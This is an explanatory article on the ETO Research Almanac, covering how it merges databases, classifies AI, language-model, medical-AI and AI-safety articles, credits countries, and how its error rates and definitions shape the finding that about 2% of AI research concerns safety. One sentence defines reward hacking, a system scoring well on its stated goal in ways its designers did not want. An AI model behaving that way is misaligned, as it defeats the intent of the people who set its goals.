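# The ETO Research Almanac: measuring research output in AI and AI safety

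## What the Research Almanac is and how it counts articles

The Research Almanac is a free online dashboard of statistics on research in artificial intelligence (AI) and related fields such as cybersecurity, biology and chip design. For each field, it shows how many research articles were published over a six-year period, how fast yearly output grew, which countries, universities and companies the authors worked in, and how often the articles were cited. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which publishes free data tools on new technologies, runs the dashboard. ETO is a project of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, and CSET's data team maintains the site. The Almanac's best-known figure is an estimate that about 2% of AI research concerns safety.

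The Research Almanac uses bibliometrics, the measurement of research by counting publications and citations. These counts show roughly how much research there is, who writes it, and how both change over time, but they cannot show whether the research is any good.

In *ETO Research Almanac*, Arnold, Melot and colleagues (2023) announced the Almanac's launch on 19 May 2023. The first version covered only AI. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) already had more elaborate tools, such as the Map of Science, which groups the world's research literature into clusters of related articles. It offered the Almanac as a quick overview for questions such as how much English-language AI research deals with safety, or how many computer vision articles are eventually cited in patents.

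The first figures to attract wide notice covered 2017 to 2022. A second release covered 2018 to 2023, and the current one, introduced in 2026 in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, covers 2019 to 2024. The 2026 update added eleven topics, including AI in medicine, AI in cyber defence and adversarial machine learning (the study of inputs designed to fool a model), bringing the number of topic pages to more than 20. The site was last updated on 11 August 2026, according to ETO's *Research Almanac* home page. ETO has also changed its data and methods between releases, so figures published in 2024 and 2026 can differ even where the research they measure has not changed.

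A grant from the Alfred P. Sloan Foundation, an American funder of science, paid for part of the work of sorting articles into topics. CSET as a whole has received over $100 million from Open Philanthropy, according to Semafor's *Despite the AI safety hype, a new study finds little research* (2024). Open Philanthropy is a charity backed by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, a prominent advocate of AI safety. A funder who wants more safety research would benefit from a finding that there is little of it. But ETO chose a broad definition of safety, as Semafor noted, which makes safety's share of AI research larger.

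### What a topic page shows

All the topic pages have the same layout. The page on autonomy, for example, which covers self-driving technology and systems of several cooperating agents, begins by reporting roughly 23,000 English-language articles between 2019 and 2024, with growth of 165%. A table of countries follows. Authors in China contributed to 19% of the articles and authors in the United States to 18%, but Chinese output grew by 268% over the period and American output by 28%. Further tables rank research organisations and companies, and the Emerging Technology Observatory points out that carmakers and suppliers (Robert Bosch, BMW, Honda) appear alongside Google, Microsoft and Baidu.

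Some sections have a "top-cited" switch, which limits the data to the 10% of articles with the most citations in each publication year. Selecting by year keeps older articles from dominating because they have had longer to collect citations. China narrowly leads the United States in autonomy articles overall, but each country has about 26% of the top-cited ones, and the American ones average 143 citations, compared with 120 for the Chinese ones.

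In the full tables, citations per article is a plain average over six years of articles, not adjusted for the articles' age. A country whose output has risen steeply has newer articles on average, and these have had less time to be cited. Some of the gap between fast-growing and slow-growing countries is therefore probably due to the age of their articles.

Patents appear on the page only as sources of citations. Inventors and patent examiners cite scientific articles in patent documents, and ETO counts the articles that at least one patent has cited, using records from The Lens, a commercial database of patents and scholarly works. ETO's database does not include the patents themselves, so the Almanac cannot show how many AI patents a country or company holds. Patents also take years to appear, so few have had time to cite recent articles.

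### From five databases to one article

Every figure in the Almanac comes from the Merged Academic Corpus (MAC), which CSET and ETO assemble from other databases. The MAC holds over 280 million scholarly articles, up from the 260 million that Semafor reported in April 2024. Articles include journal papers, conference papers, working papers and preprints (papers that authors post online before or instead of formal publication).

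Suppose that two researchers in Texas and one in Tokyo post a preprint in December 2022 and publish the finished paper in a journal in 2024. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Documentation*, the MAC draws on five sources:

- The Lens;
- arXiv, the main preprint server for computer science and physics;
- Papers with Code, a free collection of machine learning papers;
- Semantic Scholar, a large open database of articles;
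- OpenAlex, another large open database, which many regard as the successor to Microsoft's discontinued academic index.

Automated programs collect new data from all five sources every week. The Texas–Tokyo paper may well appear four or five times in that data, sometimes as the preprint and sometimes as the journal version, and counting every copy would count it as several pieces of research.

To find the duplicates, the programs first reduce titles and abstracts to a bare form, without accents, punctuation, numbers, formatting codes or spaces. They set aside any record whose title, abstract or DOI (the permanent identifier that publishers attach to an article) occurs more than ten times in the corpus, since these tend to be short or generic records that produce false matches. Two of the remaining records count as the same article if they meet any one of three conditions:

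- they agree on at least two of these four things: title, abstract, list of references, DOI;
- they agree on one of those four and also on either the year or the authors' last names;
- they have the same year, and their titles and abstracts, run together, have nearly identical "simhash" values. A simhash is a short fingerprint of a text, computed so that similar texts get similar fingerprints, and the rule allows a difference in at most two places.

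An empty field never counts as agreement. ETO chose these rules after testing several variants on pairs of records that human annotators had labeled as duplicates or non-duplicates.

The two versions of the Texas–Tokyo paper have different years and perhaps different DOIs, but the same title and authors, so the second condition merges them. The merged article takes the earliest year on record, 2022, so it doesn't count toward 2024. Citations to either version count toward the merged article. If the authors had changed the title, rewritten the abstract and added references before the journal accepted the paper, the rules could have missed the match. The fingerprint would not have helped, because it requires the same year. Records with many empty fields are also harder to merge, as are articles whose titles appear in different languages in different databases.

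After the merging, the Almanac counts only articles that have an English title or abstract, though the text itself may be in any language. This excludes papers published solely in Chinese, for example. Across the MAC, 68% of articles have an English title and 41% have an English abstract, while about half have no abstract.

ETO's models then decide which topics the article belongs to. The method differs from field to field, and AI safety has a purpose-built classifier.

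### Organisations, countries and shares

The Almanac assigns articles to countries by author affiliation, which is the organisation an author lists on the article. It doesn't use nationality or birthplace, although the imprecise term "author nationality" appears in the notes to its tables. If a professor moves from Georgetown to Oxford, the professor's earlier articles count for the United States and the later ones for the United Kingdom.

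Authors write their employers' names in many ways, such as "Google", "Google UK" or "AI Team - Google Research". The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a program that tries to recognise these variants and link each organisation, where possible, to its entry in the Research Organization Registry (ROR), a public register of research bodies. ETO takes the organisation's country and type, such as company or university, from that entry. For organisations outside the register, ETO uses its own model to assign a country but has no source for the type, so a young company without an entry may be missing from the company figures. ETO also does not combine the parts of a larger body. For example, its AI tables list the Chinese Academy of Sciences and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences separately, in first and third place.

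The Almanac counts an article once for every country in which at least one of its authors has an affiliation. The Emerging Technology Observatory illustrates this with the example above, in which an article with two authors in Texas and one in Tokyo counts once for the United States and once for Japan. The United States gets credit for one full article regardless of how many of the authors are based there or whether other countries shared the work. Many bibliometric studies instead use fractional counting, which would give the United States two thirds of the article and Japan one third. Our World in Data's *Annual scholarly publications on artificial intelligence*, which republishes CSET's counts of AI articles by country, follows the same rule as the Almanac.

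As a result, the shares may not add up to 100%. For example, a field might have ten articles: four with American authors only, three with Japanese authors only, two joint, and one with no affiliation on record. The American share would be 60% and the Japanese share 50%, for a total of 110%.

Missing data, by contrast, lower countries' shares, because an article without a known country still counts toward the field's total. Adding three such articles to the example would reduce the same two countries' shares to 46% and 38%. Such gaps are common in the MAC, where 21% of articles have no author data and 28% of the distinct organisations have no country. These percentages describe the whole corpus, and recent AI articles may be better documented. Still, a country's share in the Almanac is best read as the share of articles known to have an author there.

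### How growth is computed

Growth in the Almanac is the percentage change in yearly output between the first and the last year of the period:

growth = (articles in last year − articles in first year) ÷ articles in first year × 100

The growth percentages measure the increase over the starting year's output, so 165% growth in autonomy research means that output in 2024 was 2.65 times that of 2019. Research on large language models, the technology behind chatbots, grew by 886%, or nearly tenfold. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *The state of global AI safety research* reported 315% growth in AI safety research from 2017 to 2022. That is slightly more than four times as many articles a year, which Semafor described as "more than quadrupling".

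A six-year period contains five yearly steps, so growth of 165% averages about 21% a year, and growth of 886% averages about 58%. The formula uses only the first and last years, so a field that grew quickly and then stalled can get the same figure as one that grew steadily.

Small starting counts also produce very large growth percentages. The Emerging Technology Observatory lists growth of 1,481% for Indian research on AI safety, with 2,327 articles over the six years. Output in 2024 must therefore have been almost 16 times that of 2019, and given the six-year total, India can have had at most about 138 such articles in 2019.

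### Gaps that affect every page

The formula depends heavily on the last year, and recent years have the least complete data. Databases need time to add new publications, and the Emerging Technology Observatory warns, as a rough and conservative rule, that the latest two years in the MAC may be materially incomplete. Ending the current period in 2024 excludes the least complete years, but some 2024 articles may still be missing. If the MAC lacked a tenth of that year's autonomy articles, the true growth would be about 194% instead of 165%.

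The Almanac does not count unpublished research. Much military and commercial work never reaches a journal or preprint server, and ETO cannot estimate how much. Companies may be leaving more of their research unpublished. Semafor observed in 2024 that large technology firms had begun to publish less and keep their breakthroughs to themselves after ChatGPT made AI a mass market. A fall in a company's article count could therefore mean less research or more secrecy, and the Almanac can't be used to tell which.

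The Almanac undercounts Chinese research because of the English filter and because many journals based in China are in none of the five sources. Earlier versions of the MAC covered these journals better, but ETO, like many organisations outside China, has lost access to that material. The Almanac therefore probably understates China's lead over the United States in number of articles where it shows one, and the order is less certain where it shows China behind.

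Outsiders cannot fix these problems themselves, because the MAC contains data licensed from commercial providers that ETO is not allowed to release in raw form. ETO does publish the matching rules and the code for removing duplicates, so critics can examine how the counting works. Without the raw data, however, they cannot recount the 280 million records using a different rule.

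## Counting AI, large language models and AI in medicine

To count the articles on a topic, ETO first has to decide which articles belong to that topic. Databases usually sort research by academic discipline, such as biology or geology, but AI cuts across disciplines. According to ETO's *New features*, there is no universally accepted way to identify AI articles. Keyword searches miss articles as researchers' vocabulary changes, and experts cannot read millions of abstracts. ETO therefore uses models to classify articles, with a different kind of model for AI as a whole, for large language models and for medicine. The choice of model affects the size of each count.

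### AI as a whole

ETO bases its definition of AI as a whole on how researchers categorize their own papers. Authors choose one or more subject categories when they post a paper on arXiv, and arXiv's editors check the choice. In *AI on AI*, Toney-Wails, Schoeberl and Dunham (2024) counted a paper as AI if it had at least one of seven categories: artificial intelligence, computation and language, computer vision, multiagent systems, robotics, machine learning under computer science, and machine learning under statistics. All other arXiv papers served as examples of non-AI research. Of about 1.56 million papers, some 247,000, or 16%, counted as AI.

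The researchers used these papers to further train SPECTER, a language model already trained on scientific papers and the citations between them. The resulting classifier uses an article's title and abstract to label it as AI or not. On arXiv papers held back for testing, 89% of the papers it labeled as AI had an AI category (its precision), and it found 87% of the papers that had one (its recall).

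ETO runs this classifier over all the other English-language articles in the MAC from 2010 or later. It also runs separate SPECTER models for computer vision, natural language processing and robotics. If one of these models tags an article that the general AI model did not, ETO adds the AI tag too. In the 2017–2022 release, computer vision made up 32% of AI articles, robotics 15% and natural language processing 11%. At least 42% of AI articles therefore had none of these three tags and were counted as AI by the general model alone.

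The classifier is less reliable outside arXiv. Toney-Wails and colleagues ran it on about 50,800 papers from 13 leading AI conferences. It accepted 73% of the papers, when ideally it would have accepted nearly all of them. The rate was 93% at EMNLP, a language-processing conference, but only 21% at the main conferences on the web and on information retrieval. In *Identifying AI Research*, Schoeberl, Toney and Dunham (2023) had found an acceptance rate of 81% on a larger collection from the same conferences. Some rejections look reasonable, such as a study measuring trade on the anonymous online marketplace Silk Road, but others don't, such as a paper on optimisation algorithms from NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences.

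A different set of training labels would have changed the count. Toney-Wails and colleagues also had OpenAI's GPT models label about 76,000 articles from across the sciences, and trained a second SPECTER classifier on those labels. This classifier found 82% of the conference papers, but its precision on its own test set was 70%. The Almanac uses the arXiv-trained classifier.

The classifier's 89% precision may not hold across the MAC either, because precision depends on how common AI articles are. The arXiv test figures imply that the classifier wrongly accepts about 2% of non-AI papers. Toney-Wails and colleagues cite an estimate that AI makes up 3.8% of all scientific literature, compared with 16% of their arXiv papers. At a 3.8% share, the same error rate would reduce precision to about 63%. This is probably too low, since arXiv's non-AI papers are mostly mathematics, physics and other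 computer science, which are easier to mistake for AI than articles in fields such as history. The true figure is probably between 63% and 89%.

Schoeberl and colleagues also compared the arXiv-trained classifier with three other methods on the same 72.6 million publications:

| Method | AI articles found | With Chinese authors | With US authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 2.49 million | 44% | 13% |
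| Embedding-based fields | 2.72 million | 41% | 13% |
| arXiv-trained classifier | 2.71 million | 38% | 14% |
| Clusters of articles linked by citations | 1.73 million | 35% | 13% |

The embedding-based method and the arXiv-trained classifier found almost the same number of articles, but only 56% of the articles were the same, so similar totals are weak evidence that two methods measure the same thing. Five million articles counted as AI under at least one method, but only about 595,000 did under all four. The choice of method also changed China's share by nine percentage points but barely affected the American share.

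ETO's country table implies a current total of about 1.84 million AI articles for 2019–2024. It lists 459,932 articles with Chinese authors and gives this as 25% of the total. Because the 25% is rounded, the total could be anywhere from 1.80 to 1.88 million. The top-cited figures give a similar total. China's 59,577 top-cited articles are 33% of the most cited tenth of AI articles, so that tenth contains about 180,000 articles, which implies about 1.8 million in all.

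### Large language models

arXiv has no category for large language models, so ETO could not train a classifier on authors' tags. It uses a generative model instead, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, with two prompts. The first asks for a one-sentence summary of the article's title and abstract, covering the motivation, the problem and the methods. The second asks Gemini to decide from the summary whether the work is relevant to the development of large language models, to chip design and fabrication, or to neither. As the Emerging Technology Observatory explains, only articles that already have the AI tag go through this process for language models. If the arXiv-trained classifier misses an article, Gemini never sees it.

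In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) checked Gemini's results against a random sample of articles they had labeled by hand. Precision was 88% and recall was 100%, so Gemini missed no relevant article in the sample, though it may well have missed some in the whole corpus. Their arXiv-trained classifier for cybersecurity did worse, with 80% precision and 75% recall. The generative method also needed far fewer hand-labeled articles.

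These error rates allow a rough correction of the count:

true number ≈ tagged articles × precision ÷ recall

The Emerging Technology Observatory reports more than 130,000 articles on large language models for 2019–2024, about 7% of the AI total. In the language-model test, 88% of accepted articles were correct and none were missed, so the count is more likely to be too high. Multiplying it by 0.88 gives about 114,000. For AI as a whole, the arXiv test figures give a correction factor of 0.89 ÷ 0.87, or about 1.02, because wrong acceptances and misses nearly cancel out.

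The second prompt, by contrast, covers only the *development* of large language models, although the Almanac presents the result as research on large language models in general. A survey of teachers' attitudes to chatbots, for example, is about these models but does not help develop them. A count that included all such research could be considerably larger.

In December 2024, Aiken and colleagues reported 58,764 such articles since 2010. The 2026 release has more than twice as many for 2019–2024 alone. Part of the increase must come from 2024 articles that had not yet reached the databases, but ETO also changed its corpus between the two counts. The 886% growth from 2019 to 2024 therefore applies only to the 2026 release, and the same calculation in December 2024 would probably have given a much lower figure.

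### AI in medicine

For medicine, ETO compares texts by means of embeddings, lists of numbers that represent what a text is about. It starts from 19 broad disciplines, including medicine, biology and computer science. Aiken and colleagues describe how each discipline gets an embedding, computed from its Wikipedia page and the academic works cited there. Each article gets one from its title and abstract. The score of an article for a discipline is the cosine similarity of the two embeddings *a* and *d*:

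similarity = (*a* · *d*) ÷ (|*a*| × |*d*|)

The top line multiplies the two lists number by number and adds the results. Dividing by the bottom line removes the effect of the lists' lengths. The closer the score is to 1, the more alike the two texts are.

An article's subjects are the three disciplines in which it scores highest. It counts as "AI + medicine" if the arXiv-trained classifier tags it as AI and medicine is one of those three subjects. The Emerging Technology Observatory calls this a liberal standard and warns that it tends to raise the totals.

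Suppose an article presents a new way of outlining objects in images and tests it on street photographs and X-rays. It might score 0.6 for computer science, 0.4 for engineering and 0.3 for medicine. Medicine comes third, so the article counts as AI in medicine, although a reader might call it a computer vision paper with one medical test. Because the rule sets no minimum score, every article gets three disciplines even if only one fits. Each of the 19 disciplines therefore receives an average of 3/19, or 16%, of all articles. If only the best match counted, the average would be 5%.

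Using this rule, ETO finds nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine for 2019–2024, with growth of 213%, and concludes that about 10% of AI research has a medical application. The rule shows only that medicine is one of the three disciplines closest to the text in about 10% of AI articles. Aiken and colleagues confirmed that related disciplines had similar embeddings, but this doesn't show how many of the 200,000 articles are really medical. Schoeberl and colleagues ran the closest available test, using a similar top-three rule to find AI papers on arXiv. That rule had a precision of 80% and a recall of 64%.

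American authors contributed to 21% of the articles on AI in medicine and Chinese authors to 15%, though Chinese authors contributed to more articles than American authors in AI as a whole.

### Has China overtaken the United States?

ETO's *The state of global AI research* covered 2017 to 2022 and put the United States ahead of China among top-cited AI articles. In the current release, China is ahead:

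| Share of AI articles | 2017–2022 release | 2019–2024 release |
|---|---|---|
| China, all articles | 25% | 25% |
| United States, all articles | 18% | 14% |
| China, top-cited articles | 31% | 33% |
| United States, top-cited articles | 36% | 24% |

Most of the change comes from the American share of top-cited articles, which fell by 12 percentage points while China's rose by two. Some of it reflects real growth in China, whose yearly output of AI articles grew by 119% from 2019 to 2024, compared with 35% for the United States.

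Growth alone cannot plausibly explain such a large fall, however, because both periods include 2019 to 2022. The earlier release had about 1.2 million AI articles, so about 120,000 top-cited ones, of which about 43,000 had American authors. The current release also has about 43,000 American top-cited articles, but out of 180,000. If the two releases had the same data for 2019–2022, a quarter of the earlier top-cited articles came from 2017 and 2018, and the American share was similar in every year of the earlier release, then about 32,000 of the American articles would date from 2019–2022. That would leave 11,000 of the roughly 90,000 top-cited articles from 2023 and 2024, so the American share would have had to drop from 36% to about 12% almost at once. If 2017 and 2018 had supplied a third of the earlier articles, the share would have had to drop to 14%, which is hardly more believable.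 The data for 2019–2022 have almost certainly changed as well.

ETO rebuilt much of the MAC in October 2025, as described in *Announcing MAC and Tool Updates*. It introduced a new program for identifying authors' organisations and countries, which added more than 3.5 million country affiliations and corrected others. Some countries' counts fell as a result. ETO also replaced the model that assigns articles to research fields, which affects the medicine count, and removed Web of Science, a commercial citation database, which cut about 7% of the publications. ETO found that this loss was fairly even across regions and fields and had no notable effect on aggregate figures. The affiliation changes are therefore a more likely cause of the shift between the two countries than the loss of Web of Science, though ETO has not published a breakdown that would confirm this. If the corrections were right,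 the earlier American lead may have been partly due to errors in the old data.

The affiliation data are also incomplete. Jahn (2025), in *Decreasing affiliation metadata coverage in OpenAlex*, examined more than 13 million journal articles in OpenAlex, one of the MAC's five sources. In the September 2025 version, 95% of articles from 2023 named an author's institution, but only 61% of those from 2025 did. For Elsevier, the largest publisher in the sample, the decline began with articles from 2024, the last year in the Almanac. ETO's new program relies on the affiliations as they appear in the sources, so it cannot recover one that is missing from all of them. Missing affiliations for 2024 would lower every country's growth figures, especially those of countries whose authors publish mainly with Elsevier.

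Within each release of the Almanac, ETO applies the same methods to all six years, so comparisons between countries and years are reasonably fair. Comparisons between releases are less reliable because they mix changes in research with changes in the data. The same problem affects sites that republish the figures. Our World in Data's *Scholarly publications in artificial intelligence* (2025) described its CSET series as covering publications in English and Chinese, but by April 2026 the site described it as covering only articles with an English title or abstract.

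The current release supports the claim that China leads in top-cited AI articles, though it leads mainly because it publishes so many articles. About 13% of Chinese AI articles are top-cited, compared with 16% of American and 18% of British ones. American top-cited articles also average more citations than Chinese ones, 153 compared with 115. It is much less certain when China overtook the United States.

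### Articles with no known country

The country table can also be used to estimate how many articles have no known country. The ten leading countries have 1,284,334 articles between them, from China's 459,932 to France's 40,424. Subtracting these from the total of 1.84 million leaves about 556,000 articles, or 30%, with no author placed in any of the ten countries.

This share is a minimum, give or take about a percentage point of rounding error. Articles with authors in several countries count more than once, so the ten countries have fewer than 1.28 million distinct articles. If a tenth of the 1.28 million were repeats, the share from outside the ten countries would be 37%.

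Some of these articles come from other countries, such as Australia and Saudi Arabia, which both rank in the top ten for top-cited articles. The rest lack affiliation data, and the table doesn't give the size of either group. In 2023 Schoeberl and colleagues found no country for 18% of the AI articles that the arXiv-trained classifier identified. If the same share of the current total lacked a country, that would be about 330,000 articles. For the United States to match China's total number of AI articles, it would have to account for about 80% of these, and China for the other 20%. Missing affiliations are therefore unlikely to have reversed the order, but they make every country's share too low.

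The same calculation for top-cited articles gives a minimum of only 6% outside the ten leading countries. Highly cited articles may have better records, or they may more often have authors in several countries and so be counted more than once.

The loss of Chinese sources probably also makes China's share too low. It affects even an English-only count, because many articles in Chinese journals have an English title or abstract. The corpus that Schoeberl and colleagues used still included China National Knowledge Infrastructure, a large database of Chinese journals. Of the AI articles that the arXiv-trained classifier found in that corpus, 38% had Chinese authors, and 19% had a Chinese title or abstract as well as an English one. If all of that 19% had Chinese authors and were removed, China's share would fall to about 23%, close to the Almanac's 25%. The comparison is rough, because the older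 corpus covered publications from 2010 on and left out those with no citation links. Still, it suggests that the missing journals could account for most of the difference between 38% and 25%. They probably do not explain the change in the ranking, since China's share of all AI articles is 25% in both releases.

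## How the Almanac decides what counts as AI safety research

AI safety, like large language models, has no arXiv category, and no journal has the authority to define the field. So ETO wrote its own definition, had staff use it to label articles, and trained a classifier to predict their labels.

### The definition

ETO defines AI safety research as research focused on making AI systems do their intended job effectively, with minimal adverse side effects, in real-world use. A system that works well in the laboratory may fail outside it, where the data differ from its training data and some users try to trick it. An earlier CSET study, *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* (Toner and Acharya, 2022), covered only robustness (keeping a system reliable when its inputs are unusual or hostile), interpretability (working out how a model reaches its outputs) and reward learning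 (inferring from people what goal a system should pursue).

Whether an article counts depends largely on how annotators read individual words in the definition. "Focused on" means that safety must be the article's main subject, so a short impact assessment at the end of an unrelated paper isn't enough. A system's "intended" job is the one its makers or deployers have in mind. If they don't state it, annotators assume that nobody intends results a reasonable outsider would condemn. Illegal racial discrimination by a credit-scoring system is therefore a failure, even if the designers never mentioned race. "Side effects" covers only the direct results of what a deployed system does, so an article on how widespread AI might eventually destabilise some governments would not count.

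ETO also lists topics that usually count:

- robustness, including adversarial inputs and data unlike the training data;
- explainability;
- specifying a system's goals and aligning it with human values and intentions;
- unwanted bias in AI systems or their data;
- monitoring, controlling and testing deployed systems;
- building a specific definition of fairness or ethics into a system;
- interaction and coordination between AI systems and people;
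- measures around a system, such as user training, developers' practices and governance.

Other topics usually do not count:

- arguments about what fairness or ethics should mean;
- most work on privacy-preserving machine learning;
- research agendas;
- studies of AI research itself, such as polls of researchers;
- AI used against safety problems in other areas, such as crime;
- general improvements in accuracy or efficiency.

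Public policy research is "less likely" to count, as are articles that mainly reframe a problem or stress higher benchmark scores. If an article's subject or argument is unclear, annotators leave it out.

### The rules applied to some papers

Here is how the rules would probably treat five imaginary papers:

| Paper | Counts? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A way to stop stickers on road signs from fooling self-driving cars | Yes | Robustness to malicious inputs |
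| A test of whether a hiring program ranks equally qualified women lower | Yes | Unwanted bias |
| A neural network that detects intruders on a company's computers | No | The safety problem exists without AI |
| A way for hospitals to train a shared model without sharing patient records | Probably not | Privacy |
| A proposal to make AI developers legally liable for accidents | Probably not | Public policy |

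In a borderline example from ETO, an article arguing that utilitarian ethics is better than its rivals, and that AI developers should therefore adopt it, probably would not count as AI safety research. An article on how to make an AI system follow utilitarian values probably would, because it bears directly on how the system behaves.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the field's best-known papers, is harder to classify. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe it as defining a technical research agenda around five problems, including negative side effects and reward hacking (a system scoring well on its stated goal in ways its designers did not want). Its subject fits the definition closely, but ETO's rules usually exclude agendas, so an annotator could reasonably decide either way. A classifier given only the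 title and abstract might include it anyway, because an agenda uses much the same words as a study of the same problems. ETO's exclusion for studies of research covers Roytburg and Miller's own paper, a statistical study of who collaborates with whom in AI safety and AI ethics.

The line between governance measures and public policy is also unclear in some cases. A company procedure for testing models before release fits the rule on governance measures, while a proposed law belongs to public policy. A paper proposing government standards for such tests could be classed as either.

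### What the annotators did

ETO collected articles that might concern safety from the AI articles in the MAC and from safety-related conferences, workshops and open-source repositories. Its staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 of them and labeled each one as AI safety or not. To see how consistently people could apply the definition, other CSET researchers independently labeled 256 of the articles. ETO reports that the two sets of labels agreed in 75% of cases.

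Labeling by hand is slow, so ETO also used weak supervision, in which people write many rough rules that label articles automatically. It added 15,000 unlabeled articles that had the AI tag, for a total of 17,806. It split these into a development set for writing the rules (15%), a validation set for testing the result (15%), and a training set (70%).

### From rough rules to a classifier

Each rule is a labeling function, a small program that votes for an article's label or abstains. The paper *Snorkel* (Ratner, Bach and colleagues, 2017) introduced the original software behind Snorkel Flow, the platform ETO used. In an example from the paper, a function searches medical texts for the word "causes" between the names of a chemical and a disease. It votes "true" if the chemical comes first, "false" if the disease comes first, and abstains if the word is missing.

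ETO used 83 such functions. Of these, 69 looked for keywords, text patterns or date ranges in an article's title, abstract, venue or year. A function might vote for safety whenever an abstract contains "adversarial example". The other 14 voted based on which cluster of similar articles an article belonged to. ETO's staff wrote some functions and Snorkel Flow suggested others. ETO kept only those with at least 74% precision on the development set. Of the development articles, 99% received at least one vote. Articles received about five votes on average, and the votes conflicted on 10.5% of articles.

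A majority vote is the simplest way to settle conflicts between functions. But methods designed for weak supervision usually estimate how much each function's vote should count, as *A Survey on Programmatic Weak Supervision* (Zhang, Hsieh and colleagues, 2022) explains. Ratner and colleagues showed that a program can estimate how accurate each function is from how often the functions agree, without knowing the true labels.

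Suppose that a function with 90% accuracy votes for safety and one with 60% accuracy votes against. If both labels are equally likely beforehand and the functions make their mistakes independently, the odds in favour of safety are:

(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × (0.4 ÷ 0.6) = 6 to 1

That is a probability of 86%, whereas a majority vote would produce a tie. This assumes that the functions vote independently. Functions that look for "adversarial example" and "adversarial attack" would often vote together, so treating their votes as separate evidence would make the label look more certain than it is.

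ETO then trained a logistic regression on these weak labels. The model gives each feature of a text a weight, adds up the weights and turns the sum into a probability. Its advantage over using the rules directly is that it can learn other words that tend to accompany the ones in the rules. In tests on other tasks, Ratner and colleagues' models performed within an average of 3.6% of models trained on large hand-labeled collections. ETO ran its classifier on all the English-language AI articles in the MAC.

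### How accurate the classifier is

The Emerging Technology Observatory compared the classifier's decisions with its staff's labels and found a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. About 27% of the articles that the classifier accepted were therefore not about safety, and it missed about 20% of those that were. Two further figures summarise these results:

- **F1, 76.3%.** This combines precision and recall as 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), and it is low if either of them is low.
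- **Macro-averaged F1, 82.5%.** This is the plain average of the F1 for safety articles and the F1 for all other articles.

ETO's other classifiers have higher precision, from 80% for cybersecurity to 89% for AI as a whole.

These results also reveal how common safety articles were in the test. For the average to be 82.5%, the F1 for other articles must have been 88.7%. Combined with the precision and recall, this means that about 31% of the test articles were about safety. For every 1,000 articles, the results would look like this:

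| | Accepted | Rejected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| About safety | 247 | 62 | 309 |
| Not about safety | 91 | 600 | 691 |

If ETO spread its 2,806 labeled articles evenly over the three sets, the test set had only about 420 articles, of which about 130 were about safety. Chance alone could have raised or lowered the precision and recall by about seven percentage points.

The table also shows that the classifier agreed with the staff's labels on about 85% of articles, while the human annotators agreed with each other on 75%. The two samples may have differed in difficulty, but the classifier may also have learned the habits of one group of annotators. Another group applying the same definition might find more mistakes. The agreement between the human annotators is itself modest. If both labeled 31% of articles as safety, they would have agreed on 57% by chance. Cohen's kappa, which runs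 from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, would then be about 0.4, usually considered moderate at best.

### What the errors mean for the total

The correction used for large language models works here too. Dividing precision by recall (0.731 ÷ 0.798) suggests that the true number of safety articles would be about 92% of the number tagged. The current release tags roughly 56,000 articles, so the corrected total would be about 51,000. This assumes that precision and recall are the same across all AI articles as in the test.

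As with the AI classifier, the precision measured in the test may not hold across the corpus, where the subject is rarer. Safety articles made up 31% of the test articles but probably only a few percent of all AI articles. In the test, the classifier wrongly accepted 13% of the articles that were not about safety (91 of every 691). At that rate, it would have wrongly accepted more than 200,000 of the 1.84 million AI articles, several times the total number it tagged. Its rate of wrong acceptances across the corpus must therefore be much lower, at most about 3%. This is probably because the labeled articles came partly from safety-related venues and included many that were close to safety research, which are harder to reject than an ordinary paper on, say, faster image recognition.

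How much lower the rate is makes a large difference. The following estimates assume that recall stays at 79.8%:

| Other AI articles wrongly accepted | Precision | True number of safety articles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 84% | 59,000 |
| 0.84% | 73% | 51,000 |
| 1% | 68% | 48,000 |
| 2% | 35% | 25,000 |

ETO has not published a test on a random sample of AI articles, which would show which row is closest.

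The totals also miss safety articles that never received the AI tag. If ETO's AI classifier finds 87% of safety articles, the same share it found of AI papers on arXiv, the two steps together find 69%. That would raise the 51,000 in the first calculation to about 59,000. The Almanac's total could therefore be too high or too low.

### Is the definition too broad or too narrow?

ETO's category is too broad for some researchers, who use "AI safety" to mean preventing catastrophes from highly capable AI. *The risks of expanding the definition of 'AI safety'* (Albergotti, 2024) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone. Yudkowsky argues that extinction and unfair bank loans are different problems and need different names. Alondra Nelson, who led the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, replies that early work on safe algorithms always used a broad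 definition, which was narrowed later. Fearnley and Habli start from the older discipline of safety science and argue that the term has expanded to cover both systemic injustice and existential risk, which would mean that neither side is using the original meaning.

The choice of definition greatly affects which papers count. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to classify conference papers by a narrow definition, centred on misalignment, misuse and loss of control of highly capable systems. Roytburg and Miller's definition also includes robustness and uncertainty in ordinary models. Of 1,882 papers that they had classified as safety, only 27% still counted under the narrow definition. Silva classified another 31% as reliability research and 32% as general machine learning.

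The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a definition that is even broader in one respect, because it includes bias and fairness, which both of these studies treat mainly as ethics. Prominent clusters in ETO's first analysis of safety research concerned data poisoning (corrupting a model's training data), algorithmic fairness, explainable machine learning, gender bias and inputs unlike the training data. Probably only a minority of the Almanac's safety articles concern advanced AI, though nobody has measured the share.

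A narrow definition also has drawbacks. Silva argues that it treats harm to Black people as a bias issue rather than a safety issue. Of the 2,182 papers that met the narrow definition, eight mentioned race and none named Black communities. An audit of racial bias in a deployed system would count as safety research under ETO's rules.

Readers concerned with policy object that ETO leaves out most research on laws and on AI's indirect effects on society. ETO excludes policy research because it mostly concerns incentives for other people to build safer systems, rather than how to build them. Including it would barely change counts at machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety?* (2026) includes policy and strategy in its definition, but found only 34 such papers among 2,328 safety papers at three leading conferences. The effect could be larger in the Almanac, which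 also covers law and policy journals.

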